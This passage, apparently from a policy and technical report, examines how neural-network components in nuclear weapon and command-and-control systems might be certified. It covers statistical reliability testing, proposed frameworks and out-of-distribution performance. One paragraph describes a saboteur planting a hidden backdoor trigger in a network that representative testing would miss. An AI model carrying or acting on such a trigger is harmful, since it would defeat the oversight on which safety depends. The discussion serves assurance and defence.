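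The article's most useful part for surety may be its ranking of what the assessors need. Documentation is of medium importance. The training data, evaluation data and developer's source code are critical, meaning the team cannot do its job properly without them. Under DAFMAN 91-119, verifiers work mainly from the requirements and the source code. A rule for learned components would also have to give them the data, probably early, since Smith, Martinez and colleagues would ideally start the assessment before the component goes into a system. The final report must record anything the team could not assess for lack of access.

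Each area receives a rating of high, medium or low risk, with suggested remedies. The group calls its proposal a starting point. It does not say what level of risk should lead an official to reject the component, but it advises that a simpler model may be the better choice if it meets the mission's needs.

### The NNSA strategy and Sandia's digital-assurance programme

In 2023 NNSA and its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, published a joint strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023). It proposes using AI in four stages of a warhead's life: the discovery of materials, design, manufacturing and certification, and maintenance. Much of the benefit would come from surrogate models, networks that learn to imitate a slow simulation. Ahrens and colleagues report surrogates up to a thousand times faster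 than the simulation, with a limited loss of accuracy, but the gains vary widely. In a Livermore example that Oldfield presents, a network that replaced part of the atomic physics in a fusion simulation made it about ten times faster.

The main difficulty is a shortage of data. A network typically needs tens of thousands to millions of examples, but the laboratories have records of only a limited number of nuclear tests and relatively few full-scale experiments. They intend to supplement these records with simulated data. In conditions that no experiment has covered, a network trained this way can be no more trustworthy than the simulation that produced its data.

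The strategy would also restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to "validated solutions or to a human-in-the-loop workflow" until researchers have solved the problems of trust. This rule, proposed by Ahrens and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official limit in any of the laboratory documents. However, the strategy does not define "validated", and a person in the workflow helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. The rule also applies to engineers' decisions about weapons, not to weapon software.

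Sandia's digital assurance programme covers controllers embedded in weapons, but it does not specifically address learned ones. *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2024) describes the seven-year programme, which has a budget of $45 million. The laboratory considers today's tools for assuring digital systems ad hoc, slow, costly and inadequate. A modern chip has more possible states than there are particles in the observable universe, and a tiny disturbance can change what it does.

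The researchers build assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. They measure their progress with three exercises on test controllers. In the first, they have two weeks to update the assurance case after a surprise, such as a new threat or a failed test. In the second, they have six months to build a modified controller with as much assurance as they can. In the third, they have no limit on cost and aim for a perfectly assured controller, which Sandia National Laboratories assumes is impossible.

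The test controllers are simple and step through a fixed set of states on a single processor core. The programme also concentrates on whether a controller might fail to work when needed (the "always" half of always/never), while the Air Force criteria mostly concern the "never" half. In *Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign FY26 Call* (2024), Sandia National Laboratories invited proposals on modelling adversaries, tracing the consequences of failures, checking hardware and combining different kinds of evidence. Combining evidence could eventually help with learned components, since no single kind is likely to be enough for them, but machine learning is not among the programme's stated research problems.

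### Proposals for command and control

Policy institutes have concentrated on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. According to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. The report recommends that the organisations involved write such metrics, keep AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority, and invest in human operators' skills.

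It also recommends that, before adopting AI, officials check whether something else would achieve the same end at less risk. For example, a change in doctrine might give the President more time to decide, which supporters often argue AI in NC3 would do. Some participants worried that AI could even shorten that time by encouraging everyone to act faster.

Later in 2025 the Federation of American Scientists published a memo by a policy fellow, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The memo proposes that NNSA, US Strategic Command, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and two Pentagon policy offices write a common framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials agree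 on requirements for the arsenal and settle trade-offs between them.

The framework would cover three hazards. The first is confabulation, in which a generative model (one that produces text or images) produces confident but false output. The memo recommends measuring this on data similar to what the system would handle in use. The second is excessive trust in the machine, which testers would study with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The third concerns information security, which specialists would test by attacking the system and observing how the software and its operators respond.

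These tests are sensible, and the suggestion about tired operators is better than most. However, the memo doesn't set a score that a system would have to reach to be certified, and it leaves out the organisations that certify weapon software now, such as the Air Force Safety Center. Adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council might improve its decisions about which programmes to fund, but the council does not verify code.

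Hays describes an acceptable system in more detail, making six recommendations for NC3. Hays wants designers to put resilience ahead of speed, commanders to be able to understand why a system reached its assessment, and outsiders to be able to audit it, using teams that try to break it. AI in NC3 should also meet the "highest standards" of validation, which Hays does not specify. Hays accepts that explanations become harder to obtain as systems become more capable. The Sandia work on explainability adds another difficulty, because a commander could receive a clear explanation that misdescribes what the network did.

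Hays also sorts possible uses by risk. High-risk uses include executing a strike without human authorisation and assessing threats with opaque models that reduce decision time. Helping to choose targets is medium risk, and scheduling maintenance is low risk. The scheme measures something different from the Air Force's analysis of Critical Signals. A network that chooses the route for encrypted messages it cannot read or alter would apparently have no safety impact under DAFMAN 91-119, but Hays rates such rerouting as medium risk because it might exclude a key decision-maker from the conversation.

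The roundtable report and the policy memo, both published by the same organisation, differ on early warning. Participants at the 2025 roundtable counted it among the lower-stakes uses, at least where conventional rule-based programs combine the data. The policy fellow's memo places AI in early warning among the uses with significantly higher stakes. Both positions are reasonable if the participants meant today's rule-based software and the policy fellow meant newer models. A framework would have to specify which kind of software it covers.

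Mishra and Reiner aim to explain terms, not propose criteria. They write, under the heading of deterministic systems, that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. But a frozen neural network can be deterministic and still hard to interpret, so a preference for determinism would not exclude such networks. Their evidence for the historical claim is also thin, since they cite only a software company's article about AI in general.

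### Criteria that a component could fail

A certification criterion needs a stated property, a way to check it and a result that counts as failure. The Air Force's bit-for-bit comparison has all of these, since a single mismatched bit counts as failure. The published proposals look different by that standard:

| Proposal | Function | Closest thing to a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility method (Acquesta) | Simulation and surveillance | Maturity levels that reviewers assign by judgement |
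| Independent assessment (Smith, Martinez and colleagues) | Any system with a learned component | Risk ratings, with no rating that means rejection |
| AI strategy (Ahrens and colleagues) | Design, manufacturing and maintenance | Validation or a person in the workflow, with validation undefined |
| Digital assurance (Sandia National Laboratories) | Embedded controllers | Deadlines that test the research, not a component |
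| Roundtable report (Federation of American Scientists) | NC3 | No AI in launch authority |
| Policy memo (Federation of American Scientists) | NC3 and care of the stockpile | Types of test, with no passing scores |
| Six recommendations (Hays) | NC3 | Risk levels for each use |
| Primer (Mishra and Reiner) | NC3 | None |

Of these proposals, only the ban on AI in launch authority sets a criterion that a system could clearly fail, once AI is defined. An inspector would only have to check whether a learned component was present. The proposals that would allow learned components all leave it to others to set the standard for passing.

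### Writing criteria now, or excluding learned components

Part of the case for writing criteria now is timing. Much NC3 equipment is too old to run modern AI, and participants at the 2025 roundtable saw this as a chance to set requirements before designers commit to a design. The Air Force is also rewriting DAFMAN 91-119. If the next edition, like the current one, does not cover learned components, a programme office that wants one will have to ask for deviations, and the Weapons Safety Division will have to judge each network on whatever evidence its developer chose to collect. Criteria would also help researchers at Sandia, who can keep refining their maturity levels but cannot know when the evidence is good enough until a certifying authority says what it would accept.

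In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, argued in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was entering nuclear weapons systems without the frameworks needed to manage it. It called on every nuclear-armed state to review its systems with AI in mind.

The argument for excluding machine learning starts with the fact that most weapon software does very little. The program behind the consent switch, for example, reads a switch and passes on a message. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues observe in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* that nuclear weapons have stricter requirements than most systems but often use simpler devices. That simplicity helps engineers prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen, which testing alone cannot do. Using a neural network instead would sacrifice that advantage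 for no obvious benefit.

The laboratories' caution supports this view. *Verification of Data-Driven Models of Physical Phenomena using Interpretable Approximation*, a 2021 Sandia paper, reported that neural networks used to approximate fine-scale physics tended to fail unpredictably, and that mission-critical simulations therefore did not use them. The laboratories have become more ambitious since then, but an arming decision, unlike a doubtful simulation, cannot be rerun. Setting criteria could also encourage the use of machine-learning components, because contractors would design to the criteria and officials would find it harder to refuse a component that met them all.

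Excluding machine learning is hardest to defend for tasks that no one can specify well in ordinary code, such as confirming a target from a camera image. Even for that task, conventional programs can compare the image with a stored map point by point. They may handle snow or smoke less well than a neural network, but a failure to recognise the target would normally leave the weapon safe. A network might recognise more targets but also confirm some wrong ones, which is the worse error for surety.

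Exclusion seems the better policy for software that can affect a Critical Signal, at least until there is much stronger evidence than the laboratories have published. The exclusion would still need to be written explicitly, because the present manual excludes large networks only by implication, and a developer could argue that weights are data or apply for a deviation. A ban on everything produced by training would go too far, because it would also prohibit the readable alarm rule whose two limits a training program had set. A better clause might forbid software near a Critical Signal from depending on any parameter that a reviewer cannot trace to a requirement and check separately.

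Such a clause would not apply to most of NC3, which the manual does not seem to cover. Warning and decision-support systems already use some AI, and their tasks are often too complicated for simple code. Excluding AI from these systems is less realistic, so the case for writing criteria is much stronger. The criteria would begin with maximum error rates for warning systems and the conditions under which testers must measure them.

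## Statistical testing and the failure rates it can demonstrate

A maximum error rate is only useful if testers can tell whether a component meets it. The usual measure is the failure probability per demand, the chance that the component gives a wrong output on one use. A frozen neural network always gives the same output for the same input, so the chance lies in which input arrives next, although Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call learned algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" in the industry white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. If the fire alarm network gives a wrong output for 1 in 1,000 of the readings it receives, its failure probability per demand is 1 in 1,000. This figure depends on the operational profile, the frequencies with which different kinds of input occur in real use, so the same network could have different failure probabilities in two vaults.

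### What a run without failures can show

Suppose that testers draw n inputs at random from the operational profile, each independent of the others, and the component gets all of them right. Call its unknown failure probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

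```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0
p ≈ 3 / n        (since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small)
```

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability p. A component with a higher p would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such test runs. The limit is not an estimate of p, which may be far lower. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

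| Failure probability to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

An annex to IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, uses the same arithmetic for previously developed software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce its figures in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For functions that rarely have to act, the strictest of the standard's four safety integrity levels allows a failure probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Meeting that level at 95 per cent confidence requires 300,000 demands without a failure, which by the formula demonstrates a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

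A component has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets the target, failing on average once in a million demands, has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure, compared with 74 per cent for one that fails once in 10 million.

If the component fails once, the testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

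```
(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05
p ≈ 4.7 / n
```

One failure in 3 million trials raises the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million. About 1.7 million further trials without a failure would return it to 1 in a million, provided the testers had planned for that extension. If they simply keep testing until the result looks good, the limit no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

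The engineers will want to fix the fault, which restarts the count. Daniels and Tudor apply this rule to any change in the software, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. With an ordinary program, a reviewer may be able to show that a correction affects only one branch, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, and nobody can tell from the new weights which earlier successes still hold. If the engineers used the failed inputs in retraining, the testers also need new inputs.

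### The numerical goals for warheads

The United States does set numerical safety goals for its warheads. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) gives three design requirements:

- In normal environments, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, before the weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance must not exceed one in a million per credible accident or exposure.
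- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

These are essentially the Walske criteria, which Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, set in 1968. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia engineer Weaver, describes the confusion that preceded them. Some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, and others multiplied that by the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. An early Defense Department study had proposed a maximum of one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs. It assumed that the public would accept such accidents about as often as major natural disasters.

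Nobody could have demonstrated the Walske figures from the accident record. Weaver counts roughly 35 accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1960, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if each were an independent trial, 35 trials without a detonation would only show a failure probability below about 8 per cent. Many were not real trials, because crews kept the nuclear core of those early weapons separate until shortly before use. Counting only detonations also leaves out near misses. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one of its bombs, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

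Sandia's engineers met the criteria through physical design. A strong link is a switch that passes the arming signal only after it receives a complex pattern that accidents are extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that fails early in an accident and without which the weapon can't detonate. In the handbook's example of a fuel fire, the weak link fails at 450 degrees Fahrenheit and the strong link only at 1,100, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong link fails. If the safety subsystems fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities. Two subsystems at one in a thousand give one in a million, and three give one in a billion. Demonstrating one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many parts, though the laboratories also rely on simulation and analysis.

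A neural network has no physical property, such as a melting point, that guarantees it will fail in the safe direction first. A second network may not fail independently of the first. If engineers trained another fire alarm network on the same records, which contain no cooling vaults, it could easily have the same sprinkler fault, and multiplying the two failure probabilities would badly understate the chance that both fail.

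The criteria leave out false arming signals, and they count failures per lifetime or per accident, not per demand. A network that reads a sensor once a second for 30 years handles about 950 million demands. To keep its 30-year chance of any failure below one in a billion, its failure probability per demand would have to be about one in a billion billion. At one reading a second, a network that gave a false alarm on one in a million readings would give one about every 12 days.

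### The limits of testing

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA made the classic case against relying on statistical testing. The paper includes the arming of nuclear warheads among the relevant uses. They took a common requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

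Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix faults. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

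They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, the test time falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for one that receives one input a month. This matters for weapons because a network that confirms a target might run only a few times in a weapon's life. Testers could also run a thousand copies at once, which would cut the 95 years in the table above to 35 days. For a frozen neural network, computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than obtaining 3 billion independent images that represent real use, each with a correct answer attached.

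Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them.

### How far image classifiers were from industrial levels in 2020

These limits concern what testers can demonstrate. A more basic problem in 2020 was that learned components made too many mistakes. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared the best image classifiers with the safety integrity levels. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark, the best networks put the right label first in 80-odd per cent of cases and among their first five guesses in over 95 per cent. Their failure rates were above 1 in 100 per use, which put them at best in the lowest level for rarely used functions. A network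 that processed ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent to fail only once in a thousand hours, the least demanding figure that Lohn lists for aviation.

That comparison is now out of date, because image recognition has advanced a great deal since 2020. It was also harsh in that ImageNet has many similar categories, and confusing two breeds of dog counts as a full error. For surety, testers would count only dangerous mistakes, such as confirming a wrong target, and keep them separate from failures to recognise the right one.

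Even with better networks, low failure rates remain hard to demonstrate. ImageNet's usual evaluation set has 50,000 images. Labelling every one correctly would show only that a network's failure probability is below about 1 in 17,000, a limit some 60 times higher than one in a million. Lohn concluded that designers should build systems that stay safe despite error-prone components.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

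Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed by combining trial results with prior beliefs about the component. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who makes a claim about a program's failure probability but cannot be certain of it.

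A simple case shows how much the belief can contribute. Suppose that an expert is 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults at all, and says nothing about the other 10 per cent. The testers want to be 95 per cent sure that p is below some limit. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent sits just above the limit, where a faulty program has the best chance of surviving the test. After n clean trials:

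```
0.10 × (1 − p)^n / (0.90 + 0.10 × (1 − p)^n) = 0.05
p ≈ 0.75 / n
```

The testers now need about 750,000 clean trials to reach a limit of one in a million, a quarter of the original number. But if the expert is only 50 per cent sure, the limit is 2.9/n, almost the same as with no expert. If the expert is 95 per cent sure, the testers need no trials. The reduction in trials comes entirely from the expert's confidence, so somebody has to justify that confidence.

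For an ordinary program, code review can provide that justification, since a reviewer who has read every branch has reason to think it may contain no faults. It is much harder to believe that a network that interprets images never makes a mistake. The expert could make a weaker claim, such as that p is probably below one in a million, but that is close to what the test was supposed to establish. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the prior knowledge such methods need is hard to gather for machine learning.

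Dong and colleagues, a British group that includes researchers from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, get more out of each labelled example instead. Their model rests on an observation about real data. Inputs with different correct answers tend to lie at least some minimum distance apart, so a small enough region around a labelled example should have a single correct answer. The method has four steps:

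1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells smaller than that distance.
2. Estimate how often real inputs fall into each cell, by smoothing the collected data.
3. Try many points in each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency of use, and add up the results.

They demonstrated it on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The network's error on ordinary test data was 1.8 per cent, and its estimated probability of failure in use was 0.49 per cent. On two other artificial data sets, the test errors were 8.0 and 0.79 per cent, and the estimated failure probabilities were 0.83 and 0.52 per cent respectively. Even the lowest estimate is nearly 5,000 times one in a million.

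The published upper limits may be too low. For the first network, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. With that variance, their formula gives a limit of about 0.0088. Either the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations, or the published limit is too low.

Images have far too many possible cells to check each one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of regions. They applied this method to a simulated underwater robot and to a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. On standard image benchmarks, networks with ordinary training did worse on the regions around examples than on the examples alone, which suggests that a conventional accuracy score can be too optimistic.

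### Whether the assumptions hold

**Independence.** Three million video frames take only 28 hours to record at 30 a second. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a failure-free run over one flight is much weaker evidence than 3 million separate scenes would be. Software that stores information about past inputs can also work for a long time and then fail, as in Daniels and Tudor's example of a program that works 65,535 times before its counter overflows. A frozen network that keeps no memory between inputs avoids this fault, but it can still depend on surroundings that stay the same throughout a test and then change. Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that mishandles leap days and could run for 35,040 hours without failing before a leap day arrived.

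**The operational profile.** Suppose that in 1 of every 50 serious vault fires, sprinklers cool the air before the alarm has sounded, and the fire alarm network misses only those fires. Testers who drew 3,000 fires in the proportions that occur in real use would almost certainly find the fault. If they instead used the kind of records the network was trained on, and those records included no such fires, they would see no failures and report an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1 in 50. Dong and colleagues assume that the data represent real use, but acknowledge that this may not hold because developers often collect training data evenly across categories. They suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or adding simulated examples. For a weapon, the expert would have to predict the conditions of a nuclear war, including what an enemy might do to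 confuse the sensors.

Scoring a trial requires knowing the correct answer. The fire alarm has a written rule, so a computer can score any number of trials. For images, people usually supply the answers. At ten seconds an image, one person would need about four working years to label 3 million images, and over 4,000 years to label 3 billion. People also make mistakes. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail 3,000 times in 3 million trials, and somebody must examine each case.

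Dong and colleagues partly avoid this work by taking the network's most common answer as correct in each cell that contains no data. This method would miss the sprinkler fault. No training record lies near 75 degrees with a fall of 30, and the network stays silent throughout that region, so the method would treat silence as correct and record no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if a network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest devoting more resources to human labels there.

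Testers could measure a missile-warning network's false-alarm rate using peacetime records, which can supply huge numbers of examples without an attack. They have no record of a large nuclear missile attack, so they would have to estimate the rate of missed attacks from test launches and simulations. The measured false-alarm rate could also mislead them, because a false report is most dangerous in a crisis, when unusual military activity may produce readings that are rare in peacetime records.

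These problems are manageable for modest claims. A developer could plausibly collect 30,000 varied and carefully labelled examples and show a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for a well-defined setting. That might be enough for a component whose mistakes someone can catch. For a claim of one in a million, small errors in the profile or the labels can easily be larger than the failure probability the testers are trying to measure.

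### Why code review makes a different kind of claim

Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million or one in a billion for ordinary software either. Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional programs. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise observes that the limits testing can establish are not low enough for systems such as avionics. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". If the Air Force certifies ordinary programs without demonstrating such low failure rates, supporters of machine learning could object that it seems unfair to demand them from a neural network.

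The Air Force does not certify ordinary programs on test results alone. When a reviewer reads the consent program and finds no path that sends a prearming message without the crew's consent, that conclusion covers every input, including untested ones, and does not depend on an operational profile. The reviewer may be wrong, for instance by overlooking a branch. A second team reading the same code, or an engineer trying to prove the property mathematically, can catch such a mistake without more tests.

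Two major standards reflect this difference. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software into levels by how carefully developers must build and check it. As Daniels and Tudor report, it warns that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the standard instead has engineers consider how severe a failure could be and how much control the software has. IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing, but for software in continuous use, the strictest level in its annex requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

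Code review has no published failure rate, so nobody can show numerically how much better it is than statistical testing. The uncertainty in a statistical test is explicit. A programme office seeking a deviation for a neural network would need a failure rate for its risk assessment, and citing a measured limit of 1 in 10,000 would be more honest than citing an expert's guess of 1 in a billion.

The two methods differ most on sabotage. A saboteur could train a network to respond to a hidden trigger, like the sticker on the stop sign, and withhold the trigger until the day of an attack. The trigger would not appear in the operational profile, so testers could run 3 billion representative trials without encountering it. An ordinary program would need an instruction that checks for the trigger, which a reviewer could find.

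## Measuring performance on inputs unlike the training data

A hidden trigger is an extreme example of an input that testing can miss. Testers who sample from an operational profile cover the inputs that somebody expected, but a component in service also receives unexpected ones. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent, such as the hot vault that sprinklers have just cooled. For a network that reads camera images, it might be thick smoke, a damaged lens or a vehicle built after training ended.

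Engineers certifying a component have three separate tasks for inputs unlike its training data: detecting them during use, predicting how well the component will perform on them, and estimating how often they will arrive. Much of the research concerns detection, but Lohn points out that detecting an unfamiliar input does little to predict how the component will then behave.

Certification needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, a measure of the component's performance on them, and an estimate of how often they occur. For example, a detector might flag readings from a burning vault cooled by sprinklers, but that would not show whether the fire alarm network sounds there. If testers learn that the network misses every such fire, they still need to know whether sprinklers act first in 1 fire in 50 or 1 in 50,000 to judge how much this matters. With both figures but no detector, they can calculate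 the risk, but nobody can react when such an input arrives.

### How surety engineers treat abnormal environments

Weapon designers face a physical version of the same problem, and they avoid much of this work by specifying the abnormal environments in advance and requiring the weapon to stay safe in each. The one-in-a-million limit applies per accident, so it does not depend on how often accidents happen. The weapon also does not have to detect a fire, because the weak link fails at its set temperature whatever the heat source.

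This works because a few physical quantities describe a fire, and because more heat only pushes the weak link further in the safe direction. Neither is true of images, where smoke can be thin or thick, in front of the target or behind it, and mixed with snow or glare, and no single scale orders these variations from harmless to dangerous. Even the fire alarm network, which has only two inputs, can sound in a cold vault and stay silent in a warmer one.

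The closest equivalent for a learned component would be a list of unfamiliar conditions with a strict limit on dangerous errors in each, however rare the condition. These limits are much harder to meet than a limit on the average over all inputs, because good performance in clear weather can no longer offset failures in smoke.

### How quickly accuracy falls

AI has a reputation for being brittle, meaning it works well within its design limits and breaks down just outside them. Lohn tested this in 2020 by degrading each of 1,000 random ImageNet images in ten ways, at ten levels of severity.

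| Degradation | Most severe level |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 10 pixels |
| Average blur | Window of 20 pixels |
| Motion blur | Kernel of 25 pixels |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 150 in intensity |
| Speckle noise | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Probability of 0.3 |
| Darkening | Intensity lowered by 220 |
| Brightening | Intensity raised by 220 |
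| One covered patch | Square with sides of 150 pixels |
| Many small covered patches | About the same total area as the single patch |

Five standard networks of the time (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) then classified the images without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but the curves had different shapes. Under Gaussian blur it fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Small scattered patches, which resemble snow, also produced a steady fall and then a plateau. With a single large patch, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, partly because the covered area grows with the square of the patch's width. All five networks did worse with scattered patches than with one patch of the same total area.

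The networks also had different weaknesses, so results for one are a poor guide to another. The two VGG networks were about equally stable when the brightness changed. Inception and Xception were about equally stable when Lohn added noise, but Inception did badly on darkened and brightened images.

Because the decline is gradual, testers can measure accuracy at a few levels of degradation and estimate it in between. But the smooth curve is an average over 1,000 images. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a network that confirms a target may get only one image. A sample of 1,000 is also small for surety, since even a run without failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Lohn also varied one kind of degradation at a time, whereas the sprinkler fault appears only when two readings combine.

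Lohn argues that the decline is not starkly different from what people experience, but did not test people on the degraded images. The comparison rests partly on published results for a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, which can be read less favourably to the machine. Between one set of clearly read sentences and a set of real noisy recordings, the machine's word error rate rose about sevenfold, from 3.1 to 21.6 per cent, while the rate for people slightly more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.8 per cent.

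### Newer models and newer tests

Progress in image recognition has made older tests less informative. ImageNet-C, for years the standard benchmark for degraded images, uses blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on images from the web have already seen all of these. A high score may therefore show only that a model is familiar with these kinds of degradation.

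One study tested 58 vision models, and 19 people under laboratory conditions, on sorting images into 16 broad classes. It used six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with unrelated image patches. One large model correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the undistorted images, 88.2 per cent of those whose brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern, 45.2 per cent of the mosaics and 24.6 per cent of the images with added patches. After training on the same distortions, it correctly classified 67.4 per cent of the patched images, so the patches had not destroyed all the useful information.

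The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. These results weaken the old claim that models fail on strange images where people succeed. But matching or beating people here does not bring models close to surety levels, because people also fail often on images like these. The evaluation also included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, and current models would probably do better.

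People and models also made different mistakes. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. A reviewer who picks test images that look difficult may therefore miss images that are difficult for the network.

Web-scale training has also made it harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, selects out-of-distribution examples automatically. If a weapon developer started from a model trained on billions of web images, verifiers could not judge which conditions were new to it without access to those images.

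### Graded levels and the weight of rare inputs

Lohn proposes sorting inputs into levels by how far they depart from the training data: in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat out of distribution, far out, and very far out. Certifiers would estimate how often each level occurs and set a tolerated failure rate for it. Testers would then measure performance at each level, using artificial examples where real ones are scarce. Statisticians have several formulas for the distance between an input and a set of data, but Lohn suspects that certifiers may have to rely on judgement. The car industry does this when it grades how severe a hazard is and how easily a driver could control it.

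Three levels are enough to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that 99 per cent of a component's inputs are familiar, 0.9 per cent are near misses and 0.1 per cent are far off, with failure probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.5 (all the figures are invented):

```
familiar      0.990 × 0.0001 = 0.000099
near misses   0.009 × 0.01   = 0.000090
far off       0.001 × 0.5    = 0.000500
overall                        0.000689
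```

The overall failure probability is about 0.0007, seven times the figure for familiar inputs. Inputs that occur one time in a thousand cause nearly three quarters of the failures. Making the network perfect on familiar inputs would remove only 14 per cent of the failures.

The result therefore depends mostly on the 0.1 per cent, which is also the figure that testers know least about. If that guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, with the difference coming out of the familiar share, the answer changes as follows:

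| Share of far-off inputs | Overall failure probability | Part caused by far-off inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.00024 | 21 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.00069 | 73 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.0052 | 96 per cent |

The highest answer is more than 20 times the lowest, although the network is the same. For far-off inputs to contribute less than one failure in a million, they must make up less than 2 in a million of all inputs. Confirming that would take about 1.5 million independent observations from real use, with no far-off inputs among them.

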